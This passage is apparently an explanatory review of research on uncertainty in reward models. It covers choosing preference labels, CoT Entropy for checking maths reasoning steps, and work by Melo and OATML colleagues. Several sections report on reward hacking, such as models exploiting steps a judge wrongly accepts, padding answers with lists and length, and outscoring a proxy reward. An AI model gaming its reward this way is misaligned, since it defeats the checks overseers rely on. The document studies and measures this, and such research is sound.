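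*ActiveUltraFeedback* matched or beat fixed ways of choosing answer pairs with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. But a rule designed to reduce uncertainty mostly selected weak answers from smaller, older language models, because the strongest models almost always received near-perfect scores, which left little uncertainty about them. Choosing only strong answers did not solve the problem, because two excellent answers offer little contrast to learn from. BAL-PM has no term for answer quality, so it could also use many labels on weak answers if the pool came from a similar mix of models.

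The clearest negative results concern a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues. It picks the prompts where the language model's answers vary most, then picks the pair of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large difference means a confident prediction, so the second step is nearly the opposite of seeking uncertainty. Lin and colleagues found that the method did worse than random choice on the language model Llama 2. They suggest that it helps early on, when many confident predictions are wrong, but later collects labels the model could have predicted. Their own method, which selects comparisons unlike those already labelled, gave higher rewards than random choice. They expect selection rules to differ less on very noisy data and with larger models.

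Oh et al. tested a version of Muldrew's method on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice did better. The active method's main benefit was stability. On Gemma-2B, with a safety-focused judge, random choice lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while the active method left it almost unchanged.

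This is weak evidence against BAL-PM, because BAL-PM chooses comparisons by a different principle. Oh and colleagues say they did not test rules that seek variety or combine it with uncertainty. Their explanation for the result could apply to BAL-PM, though. In their experiments the language model wrote new answers throughout training, and they think these answers were so informative that a random sample worked well. BAL-PM's savings come from a fixed pool of old summaries, which may contain more redundant comparisons to avoid.

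## Uncertainty in checking reasoning steps, and the papers that followed

*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to spot unreliable verdicts on solutions to mathematics problems, whereas BAL-PM uses it to choose labels. Zihuiwen Ye is the first author, Melo and Younesse Kaddar contributed equally, and the other authors are Phil Blunsom, Sam Staton and Yarin Gal.

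### Scoring a solution step by step

A reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model scores each step instead. In Ye and colleagues' paper, a step's reward is the probability that it contains no error, and a solution's reward is the product of its steps' rewards. This means a single misjudged step can ruin the score of a good solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a reward of about 0.60, but if the model wrongly gives one of them 10%, the reward drops to about 0.06.

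Human labels for reasoning steps are expensive, and automatic ones are noisy. Process reward models are also vulnerable to reward hacking.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2025) uses uncertainty to decide where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. It splits a solution wherever the solver's uncertainty about the next word is very high, then follows the two most likely continuations. Ye and colleagues start with steps that are already divided and estimate how reliable the judgment of each one is.

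### From semantic entropy to CoT Entropy

Their measure, CoT Entropy, adapts a method that OATML developed to catch false answers to factual questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model the same question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. Entropy based on wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so they grouped answers that imply each other and computed the entropy over the groups.

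Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Semantic entropy only detects answers that change from one attempt to the next. If a model learned a misconception in training and repeats it every time, the entropy is low and the error goes unnoticed. The method can also group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the method treated these as conflicting answers.

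CoT Entropy avoids the grouping problem because every answer ends in yes or no. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The method uses a language model as a judge:

1. Give the judge the problem, the earlier steps and the step to check. Ask for a short critique, followed by a verdict on whether the step contains an error.
2. Repeat this ten times, with enough randomness that the critiques differ.
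3. After each critique, record the probabilities that the judge assigns to "yes" and "no", scaled to add up to 1.
4. Average the ten probabilities of an error and compute the entropy of the average.

Suppose that seven critiques lead to a 5% chance of an error and three lead to 90%. The average is 30.5%, which has an entropy of about 0.62 nats. As with BALD, subtracting the average entropy of the individual verdicts leaves the part due to disagreement:

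| Chance of an error after each critique | Average | CoT Entropy | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% seven times, 90% three times | 30.5% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 30.5% ten times | 30.5% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5% ten times | 5% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

CoT Entropy is the same in the first two rows, although the critiques conflict only in the first.

Ye and colleagues also tried counting the verdicts instead of averaging their probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference between the two approaches on factual questions, but counting did worse at checking steps. One possible reason is that ten verdicts give only a coarse estimate. If every critique leads to a 5% chance of a "yes" verdict, meaning an error, all ten verdicts will be "no" about 60% of the time, and the entropy will be zero. A single "yes" raises the entropy to 0.33.

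### How well it found the judge's mistakes

Ye and colleagues used Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics, as the judge, prompting it without training it for this task. They used 150 problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. The solutions contained 1,152 steps, of which 129 were wrong. For each step, they took the judge's verdict from one critique generated with little randomness, and estimated the uncertainty of that verdict from ten others generated with more.

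The researchers measured AUROC for the judge's wrong verdicts. They also dropped the most uncertain steps and calculated the judge's F1 on the rest. F1 combines the share of real errors that the judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1. The last column below shows the average F1 over cut-offs that keep 30% to 100% of the steps, calculated from the paper's areas under the curve.

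| Uncertainty measure | AUROC (standard deviation) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 (0.017) | 0.50 |
| Similarity of outputs, MiniLM | 0.661 (0.029) | 0.43 |
| Similarity of outputs, NV-Embed | 0.616 (0.011) | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.521 (0.024) | 0.40 |
| Entropy based on wording | 0.408 (0.013) | 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.329 (0.015) | 0.43 |

The two similarity measures use a separate model to compare the ten outputs, and treat less similar outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The better one's AUROC is close enough to CoT Entropy's that their spreads overlap. These spreads come from five runs on the same 150 problems, so they don't include the variation between sets of problems. CoT Entropy clearly beats random scores, but its lead over the best rival could be due to chance.

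In P(True), the judge estimates how likely its own verdict is to be true. P(True) has an AUROC of 0.329, which is worse than chance, but reversing its ranking would give 0.671, almost as good as CoT Entropy. The paper doesn't explain this, and P(True) beat random scores on F1, so it's hard to say how weak a baseline it is.

The judge itself performed poorly, with an F1 of only 0.40 on all the steps, up from 0.35 when it gave verdicts without critiques. Its accuracy was 77%, while a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 89%. These figures imply that it caught about 87 of the 129 errors and wrongly flagged about 218 correct steps.

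Most of the judge's mistakes were therefore false alarms, and an uncertainty measure could score well by detecting only those. To prevent reward hacking, it would also need to detect the roughly 42 errors that the judge missed, because a language model in training is rewarded for wrong steps that the judge accepts. The paper doesn't report results for the two kinds of mistake separately.

The compute required is another obstacle to using CoT Entropy in training. At 11 critiques per step, an average solution of 7.7 steps needs about 85 critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model.

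### Why predictive uncertainty works best here

In the BAL-PM experiments, epistemic uncertainty was better than predictive uncertainty for choosing labels, but Ye and colleagues found the reverse for checking reasoning steps. When they dropped uncertain steps, predictive uncertainty gave the best F1, and epistemic uncertainty came close behind. Aleatoric uncertainty was worse than both but still better than random.

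The difference arises because noise is a distraction when choosing which labels to collect, but someone deciding whether to trust a verdict needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, whatever the reason. In the first two rows of the worked case, the judge gives the step the same 30.5% chance of an error, so a "no error" verdict is equally doubtful in both.

Because epistemic uncertainty detected mistakes almost as well as total uncertainty, Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the detected mistakes come from the judge's lack of knowledge rather than noisy labels. But the method could produce this pattern by itself, because a critique that claims to find an error will usually lead to a confident "yes", and one that finds none will usually lead to a confident "no". If the verdicts in the worked case were 1% and 99% instead of 5% and 90%, about nine tenths of the entropy would count as epistemic,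 however noisy the human labels were.

### Whether varied critiques amount to a posterior

BALD averages over a posterior, the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data. Ye and colleagues replace the parameters with critiques and also call the judge's distribution over critiques a posterior.

The average over critiques estimates how often this judge would say "yes" if it wrote a new critique each time, and more critiques make the estimate more precise. It's harder to justify treating disagreement among the critiques as epistemic uncertainty, because the formula conditions the posterior on a dataset in the prompt. The prompt printed in the paper contains instructions, the problem and the steps, but no labelled examples.

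All ten critiques also come from a single set of parameters. If the judge has learned a wrong rule for inequalities, it may apply that rule in every critique, and CoT Entropy will then be close to zero. More random sampling can make the critiques disagree more, which would raise the "epistemic" part even though the judge's parameters haven't changed.

One could test the interpretation by training the judge on more labelled steps and checking whether the disagreement shrinks, as epistemic uncertainty should. Ye and colleagues plan to fine-tune a reward model, which would make this test possible. CoT Entropy can be useful for finding mistakes even if the disagreement isn't strictly epistemic.

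### Evidence on uncertainty and reward hacking

Ye and colleagues also left the use of their estimates against reward hacking to future work, and none of Melo's later papers on the OATML page appears to include this work. Other researchers have tested related ideas with reward models that score whole answers.

*Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google, studied ensembles of five reward models. The researchers pre-trained five language models with different random seeds, then trained several reward models from each. They used these to select the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. With a single reward model, the selected summary scored higher than one from the original language model 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pre-trained model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. Averaging the members' rewards worked about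 as well as lowering the score when they disagreed, so much of the gain may have come from averaging out errors.

The ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When the researchers trained a dialogue model with reinforcement learning, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The ensemble could not flag these changes, because its members all gave them high rewards. The paper suggests that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but badly for answers far from the training data, where the members can all be wrong in the same direction. Critiques from one judge have even more in common than the members of these ensembles do, so CoT Entropy may have the same weakness.

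Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used uncertainty to control how much training changes the language model. RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. They multiplied this penalty by the variance of the reward, so the language model changes less where the reward is uncertain. In their main test, the variance came from ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the new penalty and 80 times with the ordinary one, and assessed the results with a larger reward model.

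The average reward was about the same with the new penalty (0.34) as without it (0.31), but the risk of ending up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%. A penalty that was stronger everywhere might also have made the runs more consistent, so it's unclear how much of this improvement came from knowing which rewards were uncertain.

Banerjee and colleagues ran six more comparisons on two other language models. The risk fell in all of them, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in two others. In these tests, a large language model gave each answer a range of scores. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true reward. The uncertainty estimates were therefore correct by design, which isn't guaranteed with a real reward model.

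Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built uncertainty into the reward model itself. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean and a spread for each reward, and learns both from ordinary preference labels. An answer's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers. During reinforcement learning, the language model receives

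r′ = r − λu

where r is the mean reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To detect reward hacking, Sun and colleagues split the preference data in half. They trained PURM on one half and an ordinary reward model on the other, and used the second model's scores as a stand-in for the true reward. When a standard reward model guided training, these scores began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, they kept rising until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. An ensemble of five standard models delayed the fall only slightly. PURM worked well with λ set to 10, but at 100 the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

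PURM therefore delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and even the delay is uncertain. *Helping or Herding?* found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models could miss hacking that an independent language model detected. PURM's evaluator was trained on different examples than its reward models, but they came from the same datasets, so it may also have missed some hacking.

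The overlap measure also shrinks the penalty for an answer that scores far above the rest, even though such a score can be a sign of reward hacking. If every reward has a standard deviation of 1, an answer with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while an answer four points higher has an overlap of only 0.14 and so a smaller penalty. Sun and colleagues compare each answer with up to 10,000 recent ones, so this effect should fade once high scores become common.

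### Melo's other papers

Melo's other recent work is mostly about how models learn and less about reward uncertainty. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) studied models that learn a series of tasks and tend to forget the earlier ones in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. A common Bayesian remedy keeps an approximate posterior over the model's parameters and holds each new posterior close to the last, but approximation errors then build up from task to task. The paper's method uses several past posteriors, so a single bad one has less influence. On a hard version of a digit-recognition test, it kept an average accuracy of about 90% after all the tasks.

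Unlike the distribution over critiques, this is a posterior over parameters, which the model updates with data. The paper doesn't involve reward models. Its method might suit a reward model that must learn from new labels without keeping all the old ones, but nobody appears to have tested this.

*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025; for ICLR 2026) addresses training that breaks down when a language model learns too fast. Its method, CAPO, predicts how much each token (a word or part of a word) would shift the model's behaviour, and ignores tokens whose effect would be too abrupt. The share of tokens ignored peaked at about 8% early in training and was under 2% for most of it.

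This made it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate five times higher and batches twelve times smaller than usual. Other methods collapsed at these settings. CAPO needed 30 times fewer generated solutions than GRPO, a standard method run at its usual cautious settings, to reach the same accuracy on the MATH dataset, and nine times fewer to reach the same average across eight benchmarks. The authors tested only one model and note that the limits on each token's effect may need tuning for other tasks.

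Like BAL-PM, CAPO selects training data, but it does so to keep learning stable. Its reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so it has no learned reward model whose uncertainty could matter.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) come closer to the subject of rewards in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. Their co-authors are Yoav Gelberg, André G. Pereira, Melo and Gal, and OATML also lists Wanru Zhao, as first author. They studied what happens when people publish the useful outputs of one language model and developers train the next model on them. They proved that training only on the outputs people keep is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each output kept and 0 for each discarded.

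The experiments used a program that checks plans in place of users. Over five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 52 of 1,000 block-stacking tasks to about 154. Without the filter, it solved 79, despite training on eleven times as many examples.

The paper warns that when users filter a model's outputs, they create an unwritten reward that might conflict with the model's safety training. The experiments did not test this claim, because the checking program had an explicit rule. The methods above don't cover this case, since ensembles and sets of critiques estimate uncertainty about a reward model, and here there is no reward model to examine. Developers could try to infer one from what people publish, but they would rarely see the outputs that people discarded.

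*Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), by da Luz, Brandão and colleagues including Melo, also deals with uncertainty, but in the model that solves the problem. Its method stops the solver when the entropy of its next word passes a threshold, then searches for a better continuation. On four reasoning benchmarks, the method matched or beat the search method it builds on. The entropy measures the solver's uncertainty about what to write next, not whether a reward is reliable.

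OATML's page also lists papers Melo co-wrote on reinforcement learning without a learned estimate of future reward and on whether chatbots ask for missing information. As of November 2026, the page did not list a thesis.
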